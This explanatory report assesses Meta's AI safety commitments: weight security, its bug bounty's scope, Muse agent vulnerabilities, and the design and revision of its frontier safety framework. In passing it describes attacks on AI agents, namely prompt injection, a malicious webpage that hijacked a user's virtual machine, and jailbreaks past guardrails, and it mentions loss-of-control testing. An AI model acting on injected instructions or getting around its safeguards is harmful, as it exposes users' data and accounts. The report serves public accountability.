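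Outsiders also can't tell from a company's secrecy whether its security is excellent or poor. Meta promised in its 2026 framework to explain any redactions in its preparedness reports as far as it safely could. The Muse Spark report does this for the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but not for weight security. The weight security section is a short summary, which is not necessarily a redaction, so the omission may not break the promise, but Meta could easily have added a sentence or two of explanation.

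**Whether Meta met this commitment is unverifiable.** No public evidence shows who had access to its unreleased weights or how well its insider-threat programme worked. The probable leak of Llama 3.1 405B is weak evidence that Meta's environment was not secure, but not enough for a verdict of "missed".

An outside audit would be the best way to settle the matter. The auditor could check the access records, test the defences and try to steal a copy of the weights, and Meta could publish the conclusions without the sensitive details. It would also help if Meta stated its security level, meaning the strongest attacker it expects to stop, such as a lone criminal, an organised gang or a foreign intelligence service. Meta could use the five-level scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Without an audit, though, outsiders would have to take Meta's word that it met the level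 it stated.

A new audit might not reveal much about 2023 and 2024 unless Meta kept its old access records. Meta could publish a short account of the Llama 3.1 leak, including whose repository it was, how long it was open and what changed afterwards. Anyone can now download those weights, so keeping quiet about the leak protects little.

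## Did Meta reward outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI?

Meta opened its bug bounty to generative AI in 2023, which was enough to keep its fourth White House pledge. But the bounty covers security and privacy flaws, so someone who got a Meta model to explain how to make a weapon would probably earn nothing.

### Two ways to keep the pledge

A company can keep the pledge by rewarding reports of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or by adding AI to an existing bug bounty. Meta had run a bug bounty since 2011, so the second option required little of the company.

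The two options can produce very different results. A conventional bug bounty pays for software faults, such as a missing check that lets one user read another's messages. These faults let the system do something its engineers meant to prevent, and the engineers can usually fix them by changing the code. Unsafe behaviour can occur when the software is working normally. A chatbot can explain how to grow a pathogen without anyone breaking into an account or stealing data, and the people this endangers may not be Meta's customers.

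### Where people could report problems with Llama 2

In its October 2023 statement for the UK summit, Meta listed four channels for Llama 2:

| Problem | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| Faults in the model | The model's page on GitHub |
| Risky content from the model | An online feedback form |
| Bugs and security concerns | Facebook's "whitehat" page |
| Forbidden or unlicensed uses | An email address |

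(A white hat is a hacker who looks for flaws in order to get them fixed.)

Meta did not say which reporting channels it paid rewards through, but it was probably only the whitehat page. In 2024 Meta gave security researchers a whitehat address as the contact for its bug bounty. The feedback form most closely matched the pledge's "unsafe behaviors", but nothing suggests that Meta rewarded reports submitted through it.

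Meta also let people flag bad answers and images inside its AI products. It said staff would review these reports and that it would use the results in further training. Such reports can be useful, but people are much more likely to flag an answer they happen to see than to spend weeks looking for a serious weakness without pay.

### Which flaws qualify for a reward?

According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company added its generative AI features to the bounty program in 2023 and explained in 2024 that reports on its language models had to show "integral privacy or security issues" to qualify. Meta's example was getting a model to reveal its training data, which could include private information.

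In April 2026, Meta still used the same phrase on its scope page and directed other feedback to other channels. Stein-Perlman's 2024 complaint that the bounty excluded jailbreaks and help with misuse therefore still applied.

**Meta met this commitment** through the second option, despite its bounty's narrow scope. This conclusion doesn't depend on the argument that the pledge didn't cover Meta's models. One could argue that the two options are meant to achieve the same thing, so an existing bounty should also cover unsafe behaviour once it includes AI. But the text mentions unsafe behaviour only under the first option, and bug bounties were usually about security when the White House wrote it.

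Meta had some good reasons not to pay for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are often easy to find, and many are variations on the same trick, so a bounty could attract thousands of nearly identical reports. Paying made even less sense for an open model like Llama, because users who can train the safeguards away don't need a jailbreak.

The second reason does not apply to Muse. Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark depended on the model's safeguards, so a reliable way around them is now one of the most important things an outsider could report. Meta has hired outside testers to look for jailbreaks, but a bounty would also reach people it has never heard of.

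Other programmes do pay for reports of such flaws. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which sets the terms of a bug bounty for generative AI, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails and up to $15,000 for extracting its weights. Meta could limit the number of reports by paying only for methods that work on many severely dangerous requests.

### What has Meta paid?

Meta received nearly 10,000 bug reports in 2024 and paid more than $2.3 million for nearly 600 of them. These figures cover all its products, including Facebook and its virtual-reality headsets. On AI, Meta said only that it had received "several impactful reports".

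By May 2026, Meta had paid $2.02 million that year and $28.0 million since the programme began. It listed Meta AI and open source among the products covered but again gave no separate total for AI, so nobody outside the company can tell whether AI accounts for a large share of the payments or almost none.

One payment for reporting a flaw in Meta's AI is public. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure, found that people could see other users' private prompts to Meta AI and the material it generated for them. He reported the flaw on 26 December 2024, Meta put a temporary fix in place on 24 January 2025, and the full fix was confirmed on 24 April, according to AppSecure's *Bug Bounty Research*. Meta paid $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse. The case became public in July 2025 (Dissent, 2025, *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content*).

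The reward was more than twice the 2024 average, so Meta clearly took the report seriously. But the flaw was a conventional software fault in an AI product, and the same mistake in a photo album app would have exposed people's photos. Meta's response is not evidence of how it would treat a report of dangerous model behaviour.

### Legal protection for testers

A reward is less likely to encourage outsiders to report flaws if they expect to be sued for doing so. Testing a company's systems can break its terms of service and, in the United States, may expose the tester to claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Companies can remove much of this risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow certain rules.

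Meta's *Terms & conditions*, as they stood in May 2026, gave security testers fairly broad legal protection. Meta authorised people to test the security of products in scope and promised not to sue them or report them to the police if they followed the rules. It waived any conflicting terms of service for that purpose. If someone else sued a tester who had complied, Meta would make it known that it had authorised the work.

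In return, testers had to use their own accounts or ones they had written permission to use, stop if they came across other people's data, and give Meta a reasonable time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Meta alone decided whether they had complied, but it promised not to take legal action over clear accidents or good-faith violations, which makes that discretion less worrying.

The larger gap is that Meta authorised only security testing, and a researcher who repeatedly asks Meta AI for weapons instructions may not be testing security as the bounty defines it. The promise about good-faith violations might help, but a careful researcher or a university lawyer would want something clearer.

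This matters more now that Meta's main models are closed. People can test Llama on their own computers without access to Meta's systems, though they still have to consider the licence. Testing Muse requires an account, and therefore Meta's permission. Meta could solve the problem by extending its safe harbour to good-faith safety research, even if it still refused to pay for the results.

### A flaw in the Muse agent

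On 8 September 2026 Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, that can read a user's email, book travel and make payments. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. That machine also holds the user's files and login details, so an attacker who got into it could do a great deal of harm.

Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that researchers in a private bounty programme had already helped Meta find problems in the agent. Meta opened the programme to everyone on launch day, with rewards of up to $300,000. It offered up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection affecting one user, the same maximum it had advertised in May for taking over someone's account.

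Paying for reports of prompt injection brings the bounty closer to covering the pledge's "unsafe behaviors", because the weakness is partly in how the model responds to hidden instructions. But the risk is still to a user's data or account, so someone who got their own agent to give dangerous advice would probably not qualify.

An outside researcher used the bounty programme to report a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story, says Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2. That is the third-highest of five levels, and Meta typically uses it for incidents with significant impact. The word "initially" suggests Meta later changed the rating, but the story does not give a new one.

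Meta's response was to make a safety warning clearer. It argued that an attack would typically work only if the user responded to a prompt or clicked through a warning, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). (That article also discusses other Muse flaws, so it is not certain that the argument was only about this one.)

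The need for a click makes an attack harder, and it may also have lowered any reward the researcher received. Under its *Payout guidelines*, Meta reduces rewards when there are mitigating factors, and for flaws in its advertising tools it counts required user interaction as one. Whether Meta paid for the Muse report, and how much, is not public.

The public learned of the flaw on 25 September, 17 days after the launch, when the news site The Information reported on an internal Meta document. Meta had not disclosed the flaw. The date of the researcher's report is not public, so it is unclear how quickly Meta responded.

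The programme partly worked. An outsider was able to report a serious flaw, Meta rated it as significant, and users got a better warning. But a warning alone is a weak defence, because people often click through them, and neither news story says whether Meta also fixed the underlying problem. Meta's bounty rules allow it to publish reports but don't require it to, so users may never hear about flaws the press doesn't cover.

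### Other Muse reports

Outsiders also found Muse flaws that became public in other ways. On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malicious software already on a computer hijack the agent. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta fixed the app within a day. Public disclosure can get a fast response, but it also exposes the flaw to attackers before users have the fix.

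The security firm NebuSec waited until November to publish research showing that a malicious webpage could expose a user's private conversations and that an attacker could then take over the user's virtual machine. The attack did not reach other users' machines. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that, according to NebuSec, Meta's team had fixed all the flaws before publication. Meta had not confirmed this, and the article does not mention a reward.

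Meta's engineers found some of the most serious flaws themselves, without an outside report. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, describes a rush to fix these flaws, at least one of which could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. The work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch, and lasted several weeks. An anonymous source at Meta called some of the protections "half-baked", while a spokesperson said the company was proud of its work on safety. Meta offers its top reward, $300,000, for this kind of escape from the virtual machine. That amount is sensible, but a bounty is supposed to catch what a company's own checks have missed, and Meta's checks were apparently still going on when the product launched.

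### Fixing a flaw after people have downloaded the model

When Meta fixes a flaw on its own servers, every user gets the repair at once, so it could stop the leak of Meta AI prompts without asking anyone to install anything. An app is slightly harder to repair because people with the old version need the update.

Flaws in downloaded weights are even harder to fix, because Meta can only publish a corrected model and hope that people switch to it. A company that has adapted the old version would need to repeat some of that work, and might decide not to. Someone who wants the flaw for a harmful purpose will keep the old model.

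Flaws in a model's behaviour are also harder to fix. Engineers can add a missing permission check without changing much else, but teaching a model to refuse a new kind of dangerous request usually requires more training, which can make it worse at other things. Developers can instead put a filter around the model, but anyone running their own copy can remove the filter.

A bounty can therefore do less for Llama than for Muse. Meta asks researchers to keep a flaw quiet while it works on a fix. That makes sense for Muse, where the delay protects users. With Llama, responsible users can protect themselves only after they hear about the flaw, and existing copies remain vulnerable however long the researcher waits. Openness lets more people look for flaws, as Meta often argues, but it doesn't get fixes to everyone who has a copy.

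A bounty on an open model is therefore most useful before release. Meta already runs private bounties in which selected researchers test unreleased features, and it used one for the Muse agent. It does not appear to have offered one for the weights of Llama 3.1 or Llama 4.

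## Did Meta publish a safety framework in time, and did it contain what Seoul asked for?

Meta met the only fixed deadline in either set of commitments by publishing its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The framework contains most of what the Seoul text requires. But under its definitions, a model counts as less dangerous if a rival's model can already do the same thing. Meta's senior staff also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold without using fixed tests.

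### Who met the deadline?

Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more joined later. The UK government was still adding names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed this kind of policy in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework, including Meta and nine others from the original sixteen. Six companies, including Mistral and Inflection, had published nothing. The remaining two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was about AI that runs on devices.

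The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test, grading the original sixteen companies on what they had published as well as when. It found that ten of them, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise by 10 February. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divides the same results into six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short. Meta was probably one of the four, since six others of the original sixteen have no frontier safety framework on METR's list. The Midas Project's announcement does not give Meta's grade or identify the missing component.

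Meta may have changed some details of its framework after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, dates the last update of version 1.1 to 14 July 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had already quoted the main passage on thresholds in the same words in March, so that passage predates the update.

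### How the framework works

Meta started from the disasters it wants to prevent, which it calls catastrophic outcomes, rather than from a list of worrying abilities. It reasoned that the same ability can help or harm, and that abilities change quickly while the outcomes to avoid stay much the same. An outcome had to pass four tests to be included:

- Meta can trace a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path.
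- Its effects would be devastating and large in scale.
- Nobody can currently bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill. Meta calls this "net new".
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

Six outcomes passed. For each, Meta wrote one or two threat scenarios describing how someone might use a model to cause it.

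| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|
| Automated break-in to a well-protected company network | A model carries out the whole attack, for example to demand a ransom |
| Automated attacks on unknown flaws in popular software | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take experts a month or more to find |
| Widespread losses from fraud | A model runs long scams, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money |
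| Spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small cells gain the knowledge they need; small cells carry out complex laboratory work |
| Spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known ones, to skilled groups | A group obtains a dangerous agent and produces it at scale; a group makes a lesser agent as dangerous as a high-impact one |
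| Development of new kinds of high-impact biological weapons | A group with extensive resources speeds up work on a new agent |

Each scenario covers only one essential step toward a disaster. Meta argues that if a model can't get someone through that step, nobody can use it to cause the disaster. This is true only as long as the model remains unable to do that. Meta tests a model with the tools attackers have today, but people will still have copies of an open model when better tools arrive.

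Meta then worked out which abilities a model would need for each scenario. To help novices with known weapons, for instance, a model might need graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, expertise in the relevant speciality, and the ability to explain technical material to a layperson.

Testing follows the same chain. Before building a model, Meta compares its plans with existing models to predict what the new one will be able to do. It tests an early version for the enabling abilities. If they are missing, training continues and Meta keeps watching for them. If they are all present, Meta tests whether the model could carry out the scenario itself. It typically repeats the tests near the end of training. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

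The results put each model at one of three risk thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift toward a threat scenario | Can release it |
| High | Gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario | Does not release it, and adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards cannot fix this for the planned deployment | Stops development |

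There is no low threshold, so "moderate" covers everything from a harmless chatbot to a model just short of significant uplift.

### One scenario at all three levels

The second outcome in the list concerns zero-days, software flaws that defenders don't yet know about. In Meta's scenario, a model finds and exploits them in popular, well-protected software, either very quickly or for much less than the black-market price.

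Suppose Meta trains a model that spots simple coding mistakes about as well as the tools attackers already have. The model wouldn't significantly help attackers, so the risk is moderate and Meta can publish the weights.

A better model might help a team of experts find a serious flaw in one week instead of four, but the team would still have to do much of the work and write the attack. Meta would probably call this significant uplift and rate the model as high risk. Meta could keep developing the model but could not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

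If the model could carry out the whole attack overnight without human help, and no other available tool could, Meta would pause development, look for safeguards, and ask experts whether anything would still keep the attack from causing a catastrophe. If not, Meta would keep development paused until it found safeguards that worked.

The framework has no rule for separating the last two cases. Meta defines the scenario partly by cost, so a model that makes finding flaws 90% cheaper could count as giving uplift, which is high risk. But the same model could also make attacks possible on budgets that were previously too small, which sounds like enabling the scenario, a critical risk. The difference matters because a high rating only blocks release, while a critical rating stops development.

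### Would a rival's model lower the rating?

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) three days after the framework came out. The group asked what "uniquely" means, and whether a model would still reach the critical threshold if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing.

Meta's glossary defines a model as critical if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Under that definition, Meta's model would probably not be critical if attackers could use a rival's model instead, because the scenario could still occur.

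The model's risk might not be rated high either, because the control group in Meta's uplift studies can use existing AI models, including a rival's equally capable one. On a literal reading, Meta could build a model that carries out an entire threat scenario, rate its risk as moderate because a competitor already had a model that could do the same, and publish the weights.

This loophole helps Meta more than it would help the industry's leader, because Meta released nearly all of its main models when at least one rival had a stronger one. Few of Meta's models could therefore have been the only one capable of something dangerous.

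The reasoning behind the rule is sensible, since withholding one more model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed study of these frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards in light of what competitors do. They warn that such clauses could let industry standards slip over time. Each release makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison, so the total danger can grow without any company crossing a threshold.

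The idea also works only if the two models are equally available, and they are not if Meta's is open and the rival's is closed. A fair test would compare Meta's model without safeguards to the rival's with them. Meta says its tests account for how it plans to release a model, so it could run this comparison, but it does not promise to.

### What happens when a danger is no longer new?

The "net new" test raises a similar problem at an earlier stage. It determines which outcomes Meta considers, before the rule on unique enabling affects a model's rating. Meta says it may remove an outcome that no longer meets its criteria.

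Zero-days show how this could happen. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of them in 2026, across virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. One could now argue that automated attacks on unknown flaws are possible with existing tools, so they are no longer net new. But the harm they could do is as great as before, and another model with the same ability, open to anyone, could make such attacks far more common. (Meta replaced this version of the framework in April 2026, so the case is only an illustration.)

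In Meta's favour, the test excludes fewer outcomes than it first appears to. An outcome is net new if it is currently impossible for a certain kind of attacker or at a certain cost. The test therefore does not exclude the danger that a small group of amateurs might make a biological weapon, even though a state laboratory already can. Meta also says only that it might remove outcomes.

The four criteria also help explain why the framework covers so little, because they favour sudden disasters that Meta can simulate. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's March comparison covered AI that speeds up AI research, acts autonomously or escapes human control. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The Center for AI Policy found it strange that Meta considered only misuse by people when experts expected 2025 to be a big year for AI agents. Stelling and colleagues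 credit Meta for publishing its criteria but note that it never explains why the excluded dangers fail them. The Seoul text does not list the dangers a framework must cover, so the omissions are a weakness but not a breach. Meta added loss of control to the framework's second version.

### No fixed tests, and a decision by senior staff

None of the thresholds is numerical. In two footnotes, Meta writes that the science of evaluation is not robust enough for definitive measures of uplift or of the abilities a model needs for a threat scenario. Meta also chooses tests for each model instead of using a fixed set. Experts, including outsiders where Meta thinks it appropriate, discuss the evidence, and "senior-level decision-makers" approve the final assessment.

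Meta was right that good measures were scarce, and most of its competitors had none either. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for numerical thresholds. But some companies were more specific about at least one danger. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is reached if an advance of one model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the company can keep up that pace for several months. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

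Because the framework has no numbers or fixed tests, it is hard to prove that Meta has misjudged a model's risk. Suppose a model beats most experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. One reviewer might call that significant uplift, while another might say that a real attack requires much more. The framework has no rule for deciding who is right. Meta leaves that decision to senior staff it does not identify, and it gives no one independent of them a veto.

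A note in the Seoul text states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. Meta's framework meets this standard if assessment by its own managers is enough, but not if outsiders must be able to check. The second reading fits a promise of accountability better, but the text allows the first.

The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have all the enabling abilities for a scenario before it counts as crossing a threshold, so a model that helps with one important step might not count. This is only partly right, because significant help with a key task is enough for a high rating even if the model can't do everything else. But Meta's first round of tests checks whether all the abilities are present, so Meta may never run the studies that would measure the uplift from a model that lacks one. Meta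 can still order those studies if it thinks they are needed.

Meta's rule on high-risk models leaves less room for judgement. Meta writes that it "will not release" such a model externally, so the model's benefits could not justify releasing it, even though Meta weighs benefits as well as risks for every model below critical. Meta could still add safeguards and rate the model again.

### Rewriting the framework after a model crosses the line

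Meta can lower a critical rating even if it finds no new safeguards. Each scenario covers only part of the path to disaster, so Meta investigates whether other obstacles remain. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and retests the model, which may then be rated high.

In the zero-day example, Meta might conclude that finding the flaw isn't enough, because the attacker still has to break into thousands of systems before anyone notices. It would then add a test scenario for that step. If the model couldn't complete the step, Meta could resume training it.

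This fits poorly with paragraph IV of the Seoul text, which concerns risks that meet or exceed "pre-defined thresholds". A threshold does little to restrain a company that can change it after its own model crosses it. The company would also be under the most pressure to find another obstacle when it had an expensive model on hold and competitors were still training theirs.

Still, new evidence may show that a disaster is harder to cause than Meta thought, and a good framework should take that into account. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The model would also be reclassified as high risk, not moderate, so Meta still could not release it without further safeguards. Revising the scenario would mainly weaken Meta's promise to stop development, the strongest promise in the framework. Meta could have protected that promise by agreeing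 to publish the new scenario and have an outsider review it before restarting work.

Meta could also avoid stopping development by switching from an open release to a tightly controlled product, because its framework requires a stop only if safeguards cannot reduce the risk "in the proposed deployment context". That seems reasonable, because the change would make the model safer. The Seoul text similarly requires companies to stop only when no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

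### The eight Seoul paragraphs

The table checks the contents of the 2025 framework against the UK government's text of the commitments.

| Paragraph | What it requires | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Met | Meta assesses its plans, tests an early version, and reviews the remaining risk before release |
| II | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with an explanation and examples | Reinterpreted | Meta provides all of these, but a rival's model can lower the rating |
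| III | An account of how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | Met | Meta explains how it chooses safeguards and gives examples, with little detail |
| IV | Explicit steps for models that reach a threshold, including not developing them in the extreme | Reinterpreted | Meta promises to stop, but can redraw the threshold after a model reaches it |
| V | Continued investment in managing risk | Unverifiable | Meta names three areas of research but no budget or staff |
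| VI | Following paragraphs I to V, with roles and resources assigned | Unverifiable | Meta describes the stages of a decision but not who is responsible or what resources they have |
| VII | Public transparency, with exceptions | Met, with a gap | Meta publishes its method and explains why it withholds some details of the scenarios, but not who decides |
| VIII | An explanation of how outsiders are involved, if at all | Missed in part | Meta does not say whether outsiders check that it follows the framework |

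Paragraph III was easy to satisfy because companies only had to "articulate" how they would find and apply safeguards. Meta's examples are further training, filters against misuse, blocking users in certain places or under sanctions, and releasing a model in stages. The framework explicitly promises to test how well safeguards hold up only for models that Meta does *not* plan to release, which is odd because released models will face far more attackers.

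On paragraph VII, Meta had a good reason to leave out the individual steps of its threat scenarios, because they might help an attacker. That reason does not apply to the job titles of the people who approve a release. Disclosing those titles seems unlikely to increase risk or reveal a trade secret.

Meta's clearest failure is under paragraph VIII, which requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks of its models, the adequacy of its framework, and whether it follows that framework. Meta mentions outside experts in connection with the first. On the second, it says only that contact with academics, governments and others will inform its updates. It doesn't address the third. Because of the words "if at all", Meta did not have to let anyone check its compliance, and it could have met this part of the requirement with one sentence admitting that nobody did.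 The omission alone would justify the Midas Project's finding that Meta had not fulfilled every component. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta to set up audits of its framework.

**Meta met the deadline, and its framework contains most of what Meta promised in Seoul.** The Center for AI Policy, though critical, commended Meta for keeping its commitment. It also welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling this refreshing from a company that had campaigned so hard for open AI models.

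### How does it compare with other frameworks?

METR identified nine common elements in these policies, such as thresholds, protection of weights, conditions for halting development and plans for updates. In March 2025 it found eight of them in Meta's framework. It found no timetable for tests, which is a fair reading because Meta says only that it "typically" repeats them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine elements, while Amazon, like Meta, had eight.

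When METR updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) in December, it listed Meta under all nine elements. METR gave no reason for the change, which could reflect either Meta's July update or a more generous reading. The comparison shows only whether an element is present, so a firm promise to stop development counts the same as one full of exceptions.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, examined the wording of the same twelve frameworks much more closely. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0 to 100%, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores. The criteria have different weights but fall into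 four groups that count equally.

Meta came fourth with 21%:

| Area | Meta | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Reducing risks | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

(The study also gives Meta's score for the second area as 30% in one passage, which would put it first.)

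All the companies scored low, partly because the researchers held a young industry to the standards of much older ones. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from the other frameworks would still score only 51%. The ranking also slightly disadvantages Meta, because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Meta's scores are uneven, and the pattern matches the problems with its thresholds. It had the highest score, 41%, for working out how a disaster might happen, and only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal paths. Meta also scored highest for describing the outcomes it would not tolerate. Its promise to halt development tied for first at 50%, though the researchers marked it down for the words "uniquely enable". xAI got the same score, having written only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down.

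Meta scored much lower on how it would handle a model found to be dangerous. It got 10% for its safeguard targets because it promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining how well the safeguards must work. Its governance score was below the median, and only three companies scored lower.

The study covers only what companies wrote, so a company can score well and then ignore its framework. That partly explains why Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind. Semafor noted that Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's October 2024 round, when Meta had no framework and SaferAI was still grading companies on all their public documents. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also criticised the limits of Meta's bug bounty, rates safety practices more broadly in his project AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues cite its scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta.

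The Future of Life Institute published the most recent grades in July 2026. It collected evidence up to 3 June and asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on the subjects each expert knew best. Those who graded safety frameworks considered four topics taken from SaferAI, weighted them as they saw fit, and gave a letter grade. Meta's average grade was C-, behind Anthropic (B-), OpenAI (C+) and Google DeepMind (C). The institute recommended that Meta make its thresholds measurable.

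That grade covers both the 2025 framework and its successor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Meta a D+, level with xAI and behind the same three companies. Only the 2025 framework existed then, so the D+ is the better guide to what Meta published for the Paris deadline.

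## Has Meta followed its framework since 2025?

Meta's reports on the Muse models show it following most of its framework's main steps in 2026. There is much less evidence that it did so for Llama 4, the first major model it released after publishing the framework. Between these releases, Meta rewrote the framework as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark launched.

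In Seoul, Meta promised to follow its framework. It could change its approach, but it had to do so publicly and give reasons.

### Llama 4 and Code World Model

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, two months after it published the framework. The model card describes a process much like the framework's, but it does not place Llama 4 at any of the three risk thresholds.

Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. This rules out a critical rating for hacking, but not a high one, which required only significant uplift. The card includes no conclusion about chemical and biological weapons.

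The omission is more awkward given the biology scores that Meta published a year later. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly above expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Meta's 2025 framework listed PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality among the abilities a model might need to help novices make weapons. If Maverick also had the other abilities on the list, the framework called for further tests. Meta may have run them and found no significant uplift, but it did not say so.

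Meta has two reasonable defences. The 2025 framework did not require it to publish a rating, and Llama 4 was probably too far behind the best models to be covered. **Whether Meta followed its framework for Llama 4 is unverifiable.**

Meta was clearer about a less important model, Code World Model, an open research model for programming with 32 billion parameters. It released the model in September 2025 along with a preparedness report. Meta tested the model in the framework's risk areas and concluded that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem.

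That conclusion is plausible for a model of this size, but it relies on the same comparison with rivals' models that weakens the 2025 thresholds.

### What changed in April 2026

The table compares the main provisions of the two versions.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Adds loss of control | Tighter |
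| Models covered | Glossary: models that "exceed" the most advanced | Models likely to surpass Meta's earlier ones in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Tighter |
| High risk | Gives "significant uplift" toward a threat scenario | Could "substantially contribute" to one | Slightly tighter |
| Critical risk | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards cannot fix this | Adds models whose continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario | Tighter |
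| When Meta assigns the rating | Unclear | Before safeguards | Tighter |
| Action at high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser |
| Action at critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" | Looser |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Tighter |
| Preparedness report | Not required | Required for each frontier release | Tighter |

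A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and "uniquely enables" an outcome if it is an essential controlling factor. A model that cuts the time a group needs to produce a pathogen from a year to a month is a material factor, even if the group would eventually have succeeded without it.

Meta wrote in the change log that "substantially contribute" had replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. This overstates the change at high risk, where the old standard was significant uplift. The critical threshold changed more, though Meta kept "uniquely enable" as one of two ways a model can be rated critical.

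One of the most useful changes is missing from the log. In 2025, Meta considered only disasters that people could not already cause with existing tools, and a rival's AI model could count as an existing tool. The 2026 version does not count general-purpose AI among those tools. Its hacking scenarios likewise compare an attack's cost with what it would be without frontier AI. A danger therefore no longer falls outside the framework just because other companies' models have made it common.

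This narrows the loophole in the 2025 version but doesn't quite close it. Meta still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group can use existing AI models, so a study could find little uplift from a dangerous model if the existing ones were equally dangerous.

Meta also rewrote the hacking scenarios. In the first one, the target used to be a fully patched network protected by the best available practices. It is now a network with typical security for its kind, which makes the scenario easier to meet. But the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which makes it harder to meet.

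### Numbers that outsiders can check

The 2025 framework had no numerical thresholds. The new one has several:

- **Hacking:** A model stays at moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking puzzles in every category within ten tries. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high and runs harder tests.
- **Biological weapons:** For a high-risk model, Meta gives the example of requiring refusals or safe answers to at least 80% of requests on BioTIER, a biosecurity benchmark. With standard jailbreaks, the minimum is 40% for every type of attack.
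- **Loss of control:** Once a model reaches certain abilities, Meta's examples of acceptable results include harmful actions in at most 50% of cases on a test called Agentic Misalignment.

These numbers make Meta's decisions easier to check, but some limits are lenient. A model could answer more than half of a set of dangerous biology requests under a well-known jailbreak and still meet the 40% minimum. Meta says it may raise the requirements for more dangerous models or deployments.

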